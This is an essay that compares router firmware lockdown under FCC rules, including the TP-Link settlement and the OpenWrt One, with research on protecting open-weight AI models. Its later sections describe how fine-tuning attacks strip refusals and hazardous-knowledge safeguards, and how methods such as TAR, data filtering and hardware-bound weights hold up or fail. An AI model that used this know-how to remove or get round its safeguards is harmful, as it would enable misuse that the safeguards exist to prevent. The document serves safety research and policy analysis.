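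D-Link and Netgear declined to discuss their plans with Ars Technica in 2015. According to the Täht and Cerf filing, one router vendor told customers that FCC compliance required activation codes for firmware.

### The TP-Link settlement

On 1 August 2016, the FCC announced a settlement with TP-Link. The penalty was not for locking its routers, though people often remember it that way.

TP-Link had sold routers in the US with a setting that let users choose a different country. The FCC permits such a setting as long as it is set to the US and is not "readily accessible" to users, according to CommLawBlog, a blog by communications lawyers. TP-Link's setting was accessible, and by picking another country, an owner could make the router transmit above its approved power on certain restricted channels. The FCC found that this violated section 15.15(b) of its rules, according to the Benton Institute's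 *FCC Reaches $200,000 Settlement With TP-Link In Wi-Fi Router Investigation*.

EFF and Techdirt's *FCC Demands TP-Link Support Open Source Third-Party Firmware On Its Routers* both report that the violation was in the 2.4 GHz band. CommLawBlog calls the products 5 GHz units, which would fit routers that use both bands. Either way, the case was not about weather radar, and the FCC did not base the penalty on its 2014 software rule. Custom firmware did not cause the violation. TP-Link's own factory software included the country setting, so a router that blocked DD-WRT could still have broken the limit.

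TP-Link admitted the violation and signed a consent decree, a negotiated agreement that ends an investigation. It agreed to pay $200,000, which CommLawBlog considered towards the high end for this kind of violation. It also had to stop selling the noncompliant units, make sure new ones met the rules, and run a compliance programme.

To stop people changing the country code, TP-Link had blocked every software change, including the installation of custom firmware. The FCC thought this went too far, and wrote that its software rule "is not intended to prevent or inhibit modification of any other software" (quoted in ThinkPenguin's *FCC Threat*). In an unusual part of the decree, TP-Link therefore agreed to share information with outside firmware developers and chip makers, with the aim of allowing custom firmware on certain 5 GHz routers without exposing the radio settings.

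The decree was much weaker than news reports suggested. Techdirt used the verb "demands" in its headline, Help Net Security ran the headline *FCC orders TP-Link to allow third-party firmware on their routers*, and EFF told its readers that TP-Link "will be required to allow" custom firmware. Readers in the LWN discussion who had looked at the text pointed out that TP-Link had promised only to "investigate software and hardware solutions" and report on what it had done. It also kept the right to choose its chips "in its sole discretion". One reader concluded that TP-Link could keep buying chips that rely on the driver to enforce the limits, keep locking the firmware to protect the driver, and still honour the agreement.

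The FCC was partly to blame for the exaggeration. In the title of its news release, it mentioned only the $200,000 settlement, but in the summary it reported that TP-Link had agreed to work with the open-source community and chip makers "to enable consumers to install third-party firmware". A reader could easily take that as a promise that the work would succeed. Travis LeBlanc, the FCC's enforcement chief, added that once a maker has protected the radio parameters, "users are otherwise free to customize their routers".

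No FCC rule required manufacturers to give users that freedom. CommLawBlog noted that Knapp had said manufacturers may let their devices accept modifications, while the decree pushed TP-Link towards doing so. The blog's lawyers could not recall another consent decree in which the FCC had imposed such a term based on a general policy rather than a specific rule. They wondered whether TP-Link had received something in return, but the negotiations were confidential.

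A week later, TP-Link said in a statement, which EFF added to its article, that outside developers would have to "demonstrate how their proposed designs will not allow access" to the frequency and power controls. This moved much of the work from a large company to volunteers, who would depend on whatever technical information the company chose to share.

### What router owners lost and kept

In the LWN discussion, Täht called the outcome a provisional win. He wrote that the June deadline had passed without the disaster many had expected. Users could again install new firmware on TP-Link's routers, and other makers had not made installation harder. He thought chip makers could no longer claim that the FCC prevented them from opening their code. Täht knew the field well and had campaigned on the issue, and his account covers only the first two months after the deadline.

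ThinkPenguin, which sells computer hardware made for free software, thought the settlement had made matters worse. When a maker locks the whole router, a skilled owner can sometimes break the lock and replace everything. If the maker leaves the main firmware open and relies on closed code in the Wi-Fi chip to enforce the limits, the chip company can never publish that code without putting its customers' certification at risk. ThinkPenguin argued that this would keep developers from fixing radio bugs, adding proper mesh networking or checking for hidden surveillance functions. EFF welcomed the settlement but had a similar worry, warning that an owner might be able to replace all the visible software and still not control the radio.

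Täht conceded that closed radio code remained a problem, though he saw progress on some chips. For most owners, a lock on the radio alone is much better than a lock on the whole router, because they can still install security patches, block ads and run encrypted connections. The people who lose most are researchers and developers working on Wi-Fi itself, including those who repaired the faulty driver described in the 2015 filing.

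The FCC kept looking for a compromise after the settlement. In December 2016 its independent Technological Advisory Council approved a report on how to build security into software-controlled radios while leaving room for innovation. Schultz (2016), who worked on the report, described the task as general and said the council had not asked the group writing it to judge any particular regulation.

Manufacturers kept telling the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports open-source projects, that the FCC required them to block all changes by the user. The Conservancy decided to test this claim. FOSDEM's *Is FCC-motivated lockdown justified?* describes the Conservancy's plan to build a router that ran standard OpenWrt and let owners modify it as they liked, and then have it tested against the FCC's requirements.

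The result was the OpenWrt One, which went on sale in November 2024 for $89 with a promise that it would "never be locked down" (Software Freedom Conservancy, *First Router Designed Specifically For OpenWrt Released*, 2024). LWN reports that the router is FCC certified, so a company that says the FCC makes it block OpenWrt now has to explain how this product got approval. That makes the certification better evidence of what the FCC allows than any of the agency's statements about its intentions.

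The OpenWrt developers still spent "a lot of extra time and effort" on certification, according to Crowd Supply, a site that sells independently designed hardware. The router may also need a new certification if the supplier of its wireless firmware changes the code. A non-profit whose purpose is to make an open router will accept this extra work more readily than a company selling cheap routers to people who never change the software. The project later planned a faster successor, the OpenWrt Two. By mid-2026 the Software Freedom Conservancy's *OpenWrt One* page listed the original from $125.

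Custom firmware survived, but whether owners can install it still depends on which router they buy. TP-Link now says in *Our Security Commitment* that it uses digital signatures and encryption to verify its firmware. Signatures protect owners against malicious updates, but they can also block OpenWrt if the router rejects all firmware that TP-Link did not sign and the owner cannot override the check.

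The lockouts' benefit to radar is much less clear. Neither the FCC's announcement of the TP-Link settlement nor Täht's account of the aftermath compares interference before and after the rule. A useful comparison would have to separate the effect of the software locks from that of the FCC's other changes in 2014, and consider home routers separately from long-range outdoor equipment. Locking home routers could prevent future interference, but the FCC had observed no interference from them.

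### Who may update an existing router

The FCC's national-security restriction on foreign-made routers had a different purpose, but it raised the same problem by limiting who may update a device. In October 2025, the agency barred modifications to equipment on its list of security risks. It added foreign-made routers to that list in March 2026. Millions of approved routers were already in people's homes and would become less safe without patches, so the FCC granted waivers that let manufacturers keep sending out updates that protect consumers.

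Gingerich explains that the FCC guaranteed those updates only until 1 March 2027. The agency's July 2026 draft of *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) proposed making the waivers permanent.

The limit applied to manufacturers. Gingerich, who works for the Software Freedom Conservancy, found nothing in the decision that restricted owners from installing software they had obtained themselves. OpenWrt supports some routers for 10 or 15 years after release, so the owner of an unlocked model could keep getting security fixes even if the manufacturer's permission ran out. Only the manufacturer can supply fixes for a locked router, so the owner gets no more once it stops.

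## How a router enforces a lock and why a weight file cannot

A router's maker chooses the chip, the code that runs first and the conditions under which other code can run. A developer that publishes weights controls none of these on the computers where people run the model.

### Signed firmware and verified boot

A manufacturer that wants its routers to run only its own firmware starts by signing the firmware. It creates two mathematically related keys, one public and one secret, and uses the secret, or private, key to compute a signature from the firmware file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the file, but only the holder of the private key can make a new signature. If a router's owner changes the file, the old signature no longer matches it.

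The router then has to check the signature each time it starts. The documentation for U-Boot, a program that starts up many small computers, calls this verified boot. A typical version works as follows:

1. At the factory, the manufacturer burns a short fingerprint of the public key into fuses in the main chip. Nobody can reset these fuses once they are set, according to RidgeRun, an embedded-software company.
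2. When the power comes on, the chip runs permanent start-up code. This code compares the key supplied with the firmware against the fingerprint in the fuses, then uses the key to check the first program it has to load.
3. That program checks the operating system's core, which can check the files that load after it. U-Boot's documentation recommends a different key for each stage, so that one stolen key does not expose the whole chain.
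4. If a signature is missing or wrong, the device can refuse to start, as Kicksecure's *Verified Boot* explains.

The scheme depends on the key in the first step. An owner who could replace that key with their own could then sign OpenWrt, and the router would accept it.

The manufacturer can still issue updates because the router checks who signed the firmware, not its version. Owners usually can't sign their own firmware because the vendor keeps the private key, a practice that *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* criticizes. But verified boot can allow other software. Chromium's *Firmware Verified Boot Crypto Specification* describes a check that assures users they are running the real Chrome OS, Google's laptop operating system, while leaving them free to install another.

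Some routers check signatures less thoroughly. OpenWrt's *Linksys EA4500 v3* page warns that later versions of the router's factory firmware are signed and may reject OpenWrt, and advises owners to try installing it over TFTP, a simple file-transfer method. This suggests that the check covers the normal update page but not every installation method. A check at start-up is harder to avoid because it applies however the firmware was installed.

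In December 2014, Eric Schultz told Linux developers in *New FCC requirements and Linux Wifi* that a company in the prpl Foundation had considered using this kind of start-up check to meet the FCC's guidance.

### Locking only the radio

The prpl Foundation explains why locking only the radio requires a barrier that Linux routers don't have by default. When a user asks for more transmit power, the request goes through the operating system to the radio driver, which can check it against the national limits. If the power is too high, the driver returns an error and sends nothing to the radio. The driver and the limits are both part of the operating system, so replacing the operating system also replaces the check.

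Linksys kept secret how it stored the limits in separate memory, but OpenWrt's *Linksys WRT1900AC* page says that the router's second version loaded its Wi-Fi power tables differently because of the FCC's changes. Engadget's *Linksys will let you use open router code under new FCC rules* (2016) says that Linksys worked on the problem with OpenWrt's developers and the chip designer Marvell.

Another method is to sign only the table of limits. In 2017 the Linux developer Johannes Berg proposed that Linux accept its file of national radio rules only with a valid signature. This protects the file from alteration and leaves the rest of the system open. However, the check is an option in the Linux code. People who build their own version can switch it off if they declare that they are taking responsibility for certification, so the check helps owners who want to comply but can't stop someone determined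 not to.

In June 2016, the chip designer Imagination Technologies demonstrated a stronger barrier using a hypervisor, a layer of software that runs several separate systems on one chip and controls which hardware each can use. The prpl Foundation's *Open source and virtualization provide a powerful combination for wireless routers* (2016) describes a router with OpenWrt in one compartment, the Wi-Fi driver in another and outside applications in a third. When the engineers deliberately crashed the third compartment, the router and its Wi-Fi kept working.

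Imagination had a commercial motive, since its processors were under pressure from the rival ARM design, according to The Register (2016). The demonstration was also unfinished. A news report carried by MacSurfer said that the engineers still had to make sure at start-up that nobody had tampered with the hypervisor, and that the technology might never reach consumer routers. Without that check, an owner could replace the hypervisor and regain control of the radio. So the narrow lock also needs verified boot, but only for the parts that protect the radio.

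Even a narrow lock hampers Wi-Fi research. The prpl Foundation counted nearly 7,200 scholarly articles that mention one brand of modifiable hardware.

### What is in a weight file

A weight file has no fuses and no start-up code. One of the most common formats is Safetensors, created by the model-sharing company Hugging Face. *CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes its two main parts as a header, which lists the name, shape, number type and position of each block of weights, and the numbers themselves.

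The format deliberately contains no executable code. An older format, Pickle, could run any code hidden in a file as soon as someone opened it, which made downloading a stranger's model dangerous. A developer could return to a format that runs code and include a check, but a user could get around it by copying the numbers into a plain file and loading them with a different program.

Developers can sign a weight file so that people can confirm they have the original, but the user's software determines what happens if the signature doesn't match. Fine-tuning produces a new file that doesn't match the old signature, and an ordinary computer will run the new file just as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points to Ollama and LM Studio, two programs that run compressed models on consumer hardware. If one of them began to reject altered models, users could switch to another program. Users can just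 as easily leave out a filter shipped with the model, so Casper and colleagues omit such filters from their list of safeguards for open-weight models.

### Whether harmful ability can be separated from useful knowledge

The analogy's second premise is that someone can single out the harmful modifications, which is fairly easy for a radio. In the Linux kernel documentation, each rule has six values: the lowest and highest frequency, the widest channel, the antenna gain, the maximum power and a set of flags. The sample entry for Japan limits one band to 20 dBm (100 milliwatts). Power is easy to measure, and enforcing the limit does not weaken the firewall or the ad blocker.

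Radar avoidance is more complicated because it is a behaviour rather than a single number, and it can fail, as it did in the San Juan devices. But engineers can test it, and a router's owner loses little else by leaving it on.

Nothing in a model's weight file marks which numbers matter for safety. Unlearning tends to hide knowledge more than delete it, so it is easier to separate harmful knowledge from the rest before training, by choosing the training data.

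Biological weapons are the easier example. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which filtering the training data greatly reduced what models knew about biological risks. Most people who use a model for writing, translation or ordinary biology homework would not notice the difference. In one experiment, the filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

The same filter also removed many harmless documents, and a different team found that its own filter did not work on OpenAI's gpt-oss. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works better for whole fields of science than for narrow topics. But a broader filter affects more legitimate research. A developer has to choose how much useful biology to give up, whereas a router maker can set the power limit at 100 milliwatts without affecting the router's other functions.

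Computer security is much harder. Suppose a volunteer asks a model to look for flaws in an old router's firmware. A good answer identifies the line of code that fails and gives an input that makes it fail, so that the volunteer can write and test a repair. An attacker wants the same information. Whether the request is harmful depends on what the person does next, which nobody can find by inspecting the weights. A developer that removed the ability would also take it away from the people who keep abandoned routers safe. Casper and colleagues list as an open question whether data filtering can limit offensive hacking when it is so closely tied to defence.

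The second premise therefore holds well for transmit power, partly for some areas of biology, and poorly for computer security. Applying the same rule to all three would repeat the mistake of the broad router lock.

### One router and one published copy

Suppose 1% of a million router owners install firmware that breaks the radio limits. Each of these 10,000 people has to change their own router, and each router interferes only within its own range. If a better lock stops nine out of ten of them, 1,000 noncompliant routers remain, and the problem is a tenth of the size.

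One person can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model and upload the altered copy. Others can then download that copy with no more skill than they would need to download the original.

A better lock therefore achieves less for a model than for a router. Suppose 1,000 people separately try to remove a model's safeguards, and each has a 1% chance of success. The chance that they all fail is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.004%, so somebody almost certainly succeeds. A lock ten times as strong, which removed 90% of the noncompliant routers, would cut each person's chance to 0.1%, but there would still be a 63% chance that at least one person succeeds and an altered model becomes available to everyone. These figures are illustrative, and real attempts would not be independent, because people share what they learn.

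Router owners also share methods, and OpenWrt's installation pages let thousands of people use one person's discovery. But each owner has to find instructions for their exact router model and install the firmware on their own device. People who download an altered AI model also need a computer that can run it, and a hosting platform can take the file down. These obstacles slow the spread of the altered model, but the people who download it don't have to break the safeguard again.

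### Weights that run only on approved hardware

The closest AI equivalent of verified boot is to encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved machines. Zhu and colleagues built a version of Safetensors that can do this. Each block of weights has its own key, and a master key encrypts those keys. The file also contains a policy stating where it may run. The loading program checks the machine against the policy and can then request the master key from a remote server, which makes its own check before sending it. A developer could put the encrypted file on a public website, and people without the key could not use it. In one test, an encrypted model with 32 billion weights took 95 seconds to load, compared with 41 seconds without encryption.

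Encrypting the file is not enough, because the loading program puts the decrypted weights into the computer's memory. An authorized user who controls an ordinary computer could copy them from there. Preventing this requires hardware that hides the weights from its operator.

Some chips can do this with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the rest of the computer cannot read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the process on recent AI chips. The processor and the graphics chip each produce a report on their state, and a remote party verifies both reports, which is called attestation. The graphics chip releases the session keys only after this check succeeds. The weights then stay protected in memory and on the connections between chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, reports a loss of speed below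 7% for a model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion.

Companies mostly present this technology as a way to protect closed models. Google Cloud promotes it for running Gemini in customers' own data centres. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure* describes a proposed open format, the Weight Custody Manifest. It would let a customer run the machines but allow only an approved application to use the confidential weights. The format is at an early stage. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the format's public demonstration uses synthetic evidence instead of real chips.

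Home computers are a harder case, because many protected environments work only on the main processor, which is much slower at running models than a graphics chip. *Amulet* (2025) proposes a workaround in which the protected environment decrypts and scrambles the weights, an ordinary graphics chip does the heavy calculation on the scrambled version, and the protected environment unscrambles the result. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) goes further and suggests tying each licence to a single device, so that nobody could move the weights to another.

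Some cheaper locks need no protected area. *Locking Machine Learning Models into Hardware* (Clifford, Saravanan and colleagues, 2024) tests several that rely on small differences between chips. One counts how many clock cycles a graphics chip takes to add numbers repeatedly, and uses the count as a key to scramble the weights. Two different Nvidia cards, the RTX 3090 and the RTX A6000, gave the same count, so this lock identifies a family of chips rather than a single machine. The count also has at most about a million possible values, which is very few for a secret key. The researchers state that none of their locks provides security on its own.

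Physical access is a more serious problem for any public release. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* warns that protected chips still depend on the cloud company to guard them against physical attack, and Clifford and colleagues did not design their locks to withstand someone who has the approved hardware. That may be acceptable in a guarded data centre, but if a developer releases the model to the public, the attacker may own the machine. Someone who extracts the model's weights can then publish them for everyone, whereas defeating the fuses in a router unlocks only that router.

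A hardware-bound model would also not be open-weight in the usual sense. Anyone could download the file, but only approved machines could run it, and whoever held the key would decide which changes to allow. *The Open-Weight Paradox* defines open weights partly by the freedom to run and fine-tune a model without depending on a central provider, and a key server is a central provider. Casper and colleagues also exclude hardware-locked models from the traditional meaning of the term because users cannot run them independently.

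The developer could allow fine-tuning inside the protected area, but it would again have to distinguish harmful training from harmless training. Attestation can confirm which program is running, but not whether the examples fed to that program will weaken the model's refusals. *The Open-Weight Paradox*, which favours controls in hardware, proposes that chips keep a signed record of every training run above a set size. But it points out that removing safeguards takes very little computing power, so most runs that do this would fall below the threshold. It also accepts that chips without these controls will stay in use for years.

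Casper and colleagues suggest that a developer could first offer a hardware-locked model, watch how people use it, and strengthen the safeguards before publishing the weights. They expect the safety benefit to be limited to niche uses at best, and warn that the specialized hardware may cost too much for smaller developers.

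## Training methods meant to make safeguards survive fine-tuning

A developer that can't control the computers where people run its model has to build the protection into the weights, mostly through training. It can train a finished model further to make its safeguards harder to remove. Or it can change pretraining, the main training run, so that the model either never learns the dangerous material or stores it in a part that the developer deletes before release.

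Researchers usually measure fine-tuning in steps. In each step, the model processes a small batch of examples and the training program adjusts the weights once. An attacker needs only a few steps to remove ordinary trained refusals, so a safeguard that lasts for hundreds or thousands is a large improvement. It may still not be much of an obstacle. Casper and colleagues point out that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

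### How TAR works

The first widely cited method for a modern chat model was Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR). Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion weights. During TAR training, the developer repeatedly fine-tunes a copy of the model as an attacker would, then adjusts the original so that the same attack would achieve less.

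The developer starts with a finished model, a collection of hazardous text and a collection of ordinary text. A preliminary round of training adds a simple safeguard, which scrambles the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while reading) when the text is hazardous. This safeguard does not have to withstand fine-tuning on its own. The main phase then repeats the following cycle 750 times:

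1. In the inner loop, the training program copies the current weights and fine-tunes the copy for 64 steps, mostly on hazardous text.
2. At several points along the way, it tests the copy on a separate batch of hazardous text and works out which changes to the weights would have left the copy guessing.
3. In the outer loop, it applies those changes to the original weights, together with changes that preserve the model's performance on ordinary text.
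4. It discards the copy and begins again from the adjusted weights.

In mathematical terms, the developer looks for the weights that make this sum as small as possible:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \lambda_{\text{TR}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{attack}\sim\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}}\big[\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}(\text{attack}(\theta);\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}})\big]+\lambda_{\text{retain}}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}(\theta;\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}})$$

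- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights.
- $\mathcal{A}_{\text{train}}$ is the set of simulated attacks, and $\text{attack}(\theta)$ means the weights after one of those attacks. $\mathbb{E}$ takes the average over the attacks.
- $\mathcal{D}_{\text{TR}}$ is the hazardous text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{TR}}$ is the tamper-resistance loss, which is high if the attacked copy makes confident predictions about that text.
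- $\mathcal{D}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the retained-ability loss, which is high if the model has become worse at handling that text.
- $\lambda_{\text{TR}}$ and $\lambda_{\text{retain}}$ set the relative importance of the two losses. The researchers used 4 and 1 for biology and computer security, and 3 and 1 for chemistry.

The retained-ability loss has two parts of its own:

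$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}=\text{average over } x \text{ of } \big[\,e_{\theta}(x)+\lVert h_{\theta}(x)-h_{0}(x)\rVert^{2}\,\big]$$

Here $x$ is a piece of the ordinary text, and $e_{\theta}(x)$ is the model's next-word prediction error on $x$. The model's internal activations while it reads $x$ are $h_{\theta}(x)$, and $h_{0}(x)$ are the activations that the same text produced at the start of the main phase. The squared distance between them penalizes the model for changing how it processes ordinary text.

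The results depend heavily on the choice of tamper-resistance loss. When the researchers maximized the attacker's prediction error, the error rose sharply for the first few steps of the attack and then fell back. They got better results by maximizing entropy, which is highest when a model assigns equal probability to every possible next word. With that loss, the simulated attacker made little progress at any point in the 64 steps.

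For refusals, the researchers kept the same two loops but changed the tamper-resistance loss to reward the model for still preferring a refusal to a harmful answer after the attack.

### What TAR achieved and what it cost

Tamirisa and colleagues tested the result with up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long. They used four-option multiple-choice questions on expert weapons-related knowledge, where guessing would score about 25%. The general-knowledge scores come from a broad exam that leaves out subjects related to that knowledge.

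| Subject | Weapons-related score, original model | Weapons-related score, TAR model after attacks | General score, original model | General score, TAR model before attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 35.2% | 67.3% | 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.1% | 68.2% | 56.5% |
| Computer security | 46.4% | 28.6% | 68.2% | 60.7% |

The four earlier methods compared all scored between 61% and 66% on biology after the attacks, so TAR was an advance. But it lowered general knowledge scores by an average of 10.6 percentage points. For the biology version, the loss was about 30% of the original model's margin over guessing. Few people would choose such a model over an unprotected one of the same size.

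On biology, 18 of the 26 attacks left the model scoring 30% or below, but six brought it back above 50%. Those six are a better guide to protection in practice than the average, because one successful attacker can publish the altered copy for everyone. TAR was less reliable against attacks that train a small add-on instead of all the weights, and against some that changed the weights at a rate not used in its training.

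TAR's resistance also depended on which attacks the developer had included in training. An early version left out attacks that train on ordinary text before moving to hazardous text, and these attacks restored the biology score to 58.7%. After the researchers added a short version of the attack to the training, the score after such an attack fell to 29.7%. A developer can therefore patch a weakness it knows about, but an attacker will look for one that the training didn't cover.

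The results for refusals were weaker. After fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. TAR also reduced the model's score on a conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

The paper's main claim changed between versions. In the abstract of a 2024 preprint, Tamirisa and colleagues wrote that attackers could not remove the safeguards "even after thousands of steps of fine-tuning", and they reported attacks of up to 5,000 steps. In the conference version a year later, they changed this to "hundreds of steps". They explain in an appendix that another research group had found that TAR's resistance at 1,000 steps varied with the order of the attacker's training examples. The TAR team then found that a bug had made its test attacks reuse orderings from the training phase. With the bug fixed, the protection held consistently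 for 500 steps and became unpredictable after that.

### What TAR does to harmless fine-tuning

Users of open-weight models need above all to be able to fine-tune them. Tamirisa and colleagues tested whether TAR models still allow this by fine-tuning two of them on economics texts. The model with the biology safeguard improved from 59.7% to 64.7% on economics questions, while its score on hazardous biology rose only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The model with the chemistry safeguard gave similar results. This is encouraging, but economics has little to do with weapons, and each adjustment during training was about a tenth as large as in one of the biology attacks the researchers describe.

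Fine-tuning could go much worse for a user whose subject is close to the forbidden one. When TAR withstands an attack, the attacked model also performs badly at everything else. The researchers considered this acceptable for attackers, but warned that ordinary users would have to keep hazardous material out of their fine-tuning data or end up with a poor model. A hospital that fine-tuned a TAR model on infectious disease papers might ruin it without knowing why.

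Even Cisco's rejected proposal to cut modified access points off from the radar bands would have left the rest of the router working.

TAR is now mainly of historical interest. *SEAM*, a later method, deliberately ties harmful and ordinary abilities together, so that training the model for harmful tasks degrades its ordinary abilities. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that both TAR and SEAM proved weak. According to Casper and colleagues, independent testers have found that the best methods of this type last for several hundred steps of fine-tuning, and that those that last longer tend to remove much of the model's knowledge and fluency.

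### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known test of whether filtering training data makes a model resist fine-tuning. They chose not to use TAR even for comparison, saying it was delicate and required a lot of computation.

They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. (A token is a word or part of a word.) One model saw everything. For the others, the team filtered out documents related to biological weapons in up to two stages:

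1. A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist, which another AI model had compiled from about 24,000 biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, more than 90% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small language model, trained partly on examples that experts had labelled, read the remaining documents. It returned the harmless ones to the training data and removed the rest.

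The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every document the blocklist caught, 8.4% of those in the main part of training. This filter is crude because a harmless article about a hospital infection could easily contain two of the terms. Even so, the team saw no loss on tests of unrelated abilities.

The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of hazardous biology text. The team's comparison methods, which modify a finished model, withstood less than a tenth as much. The attack was still not large in absolute terms, since each run took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more.

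The researchers think an attacker's main difficulty would be finding good training data. The dataset they used, along with its companion datasets and tests, had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, and a dataset of truly dangerous material might be harder to assemble. If someone published such a dataset, later attackers would no longer face that obstacle.

The reason for the filtered models' resistance to tampering is also uncertain. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* presents evidence from the same models that the resistance may depend on how the weights represent the model's calculations rather than on the missing knowledge.

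Filtering causes ordinary users far fewer problems than TAR does. When O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the filtered models on Wikipedia articles, the hazardous knowledge did not come back. The same fine-tuning soon defeated circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to disrupt its own processing of dangerous text. *TamperBench* (2026) also notes that harmless fine-tuning often destabilizes safeguards. A safeguard that survives it is therefore useful even when nobody is attacking the model.

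A filtered model also contains nothing designed to make further training go badly. A business that fine-tunes one on its sales records should notice no difference. A virologist's model would start with less knowledge of virology and need more training, but the extra training should not damage its other abilities.

Some developers already filter their training data. Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that it removed hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data for its open-weight model, using filters it had built for GPT-4o. The practice is also common among models trained on biological sequences instead of text. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites Evo 2, whose developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with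 complex cells, and ESM3-open, whose developers excluded a large set of viral proteins. Researchers later improved some of Evo 2's riskier abilities by fine-tuning it on the excluded genomes.

However, a developer has to choose filtering before pretraining begins. Many companies build their products on a base model that someone else already trained, so they can't filter its pretraining data.

### When the user supplies the missing facts

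O'Brien and colleagues tested how well a filtered model can use facts supplied in its prompt. With help from an AI model, they wrote 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers. In the closed-book version, the model saw only the question. In the open-book version, it also saw the summary containing the answer, and the filtered models did well.

This gap is serious because many people now connect models to search tools that fetch documents automatically. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the dangerous document, a person could find and read it without the model. That is true of a single fact, but a novice working on a long project may not know what to search for or which of several papers to trust.

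Casper and colleagues observe that human experts are better than novices at finding answers in their field, and suggest that the same may apply to language models. If so, a model that lacks knowledge of a subject would be worse at looking it up, and filtering would still offer some protection when the model can search the web. As of early 2026, they knew of no direct test on large models.

Circuit breaking partly fills the gap by making the model worse at using hazardous text in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model with circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with either protection alone. But no combination they tried withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then gave it hazardous text in the prompt.

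Filtering also works better for knowledge than for behaviour. A model needs particular facts to help with a pathogen, and those facts appear in a small share of documents, but it needs no specialist knowledge to be abusive or agree to a harmful request. When other teams filtered toxic text out of the training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs some exposure to bad behaviour to recognize and avoid it.

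The team also trained the models on false information about biological threats, hoping it would be harder to correct than missing knowledge would be to fill in. This training did not clearly improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions. The researchers think the fake documents may have made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

### Suppressing a subject during pretraining

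With filtering alone, a model can still learn what it can about the filtered subject from the remaining text. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) added active suppression. They used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trained models with up to about 1 billion weights.

The researchers first removed the documents with the most medical content, which made up 20% of the text. Then, throughout pretraining, they followed every 50 ordinary training steps with one that adjusted the weights to make the model worse at predicting a selection of the removed documents. The model therefore developed its general abilities while training kept suppressing its medical knowledge.

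To test the result, they fine-tuned each model on medical papers until it predicted such papers as well as an unfiltered model did. At the largest size, this took about 100,000 tokens after filtering alone and 2.09 million after filtering with suppression, roughly 20 times as many. The advantage grew with model size. But 2.09 million tokens is only about one ten-thousandth of the text used in pretraining. The figure is not directly comparable with the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, which measured answers to exam questions rather than the prediction of text.

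The suppression had little effect on the model's predictions of general web text. On exam questions, it did the most damage in medicine, as intended, but it also did some in biology. Compared with the unfiltered model, error rose by 4.09 on medical questions, 0.59 on biology questions and 0.16 on general questions. Filtering alone raised error by 0.44 on biology questions and 0.03 on general questions.

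The experiment also shows that suppression would make a subject harder to learn for honest users as well as attackers. A clinic that fine-tuned the model on medical papers would be doing the same thing as the simulated attacker, and would need 20 times as much text to catch up.

### Putting dangerous knowledge in a removable module

A model trained on filtered data has one fixed set of abilities. A developer that wants to give vetted laboratories a model with virology knowledge and everyone else a model without it can train two models separately, which is very expensive at the frontier. It can also train one filtered model and then train a copy of it on the removed material. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) suggests that this second approach would be fairly efficient for the developer but still costly for an attacker.

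Researchers at AE Studio, working with Anthropic, have tried to get both versions from one training run. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) describes their method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mentioned the work in July 2026 as a possible way to make open-weight models safer.

GRAM separates specialist knowledge from general knowledge inside the model. The researchers added small groups of artificial neurons, called modules, to every layer. Their main experiment used four sets of modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialized code. The rest of the model, called the core, holds general knowledge.

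When the model trains on virology text, the core and the virology module both help predict the next word. The training program always updates the module but updates the core only about half the time, so specialist knowledge tends to collect in the module. When the text is general, the program updates the core, sometimes with a random module switched on, so that the core learns to work with or without the modules.

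Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* gives a simpler account, in which the general weights stay frozen whenever the model trains on virology. In the main experiment they were frozen only part of the time, so they could still learn some virology.

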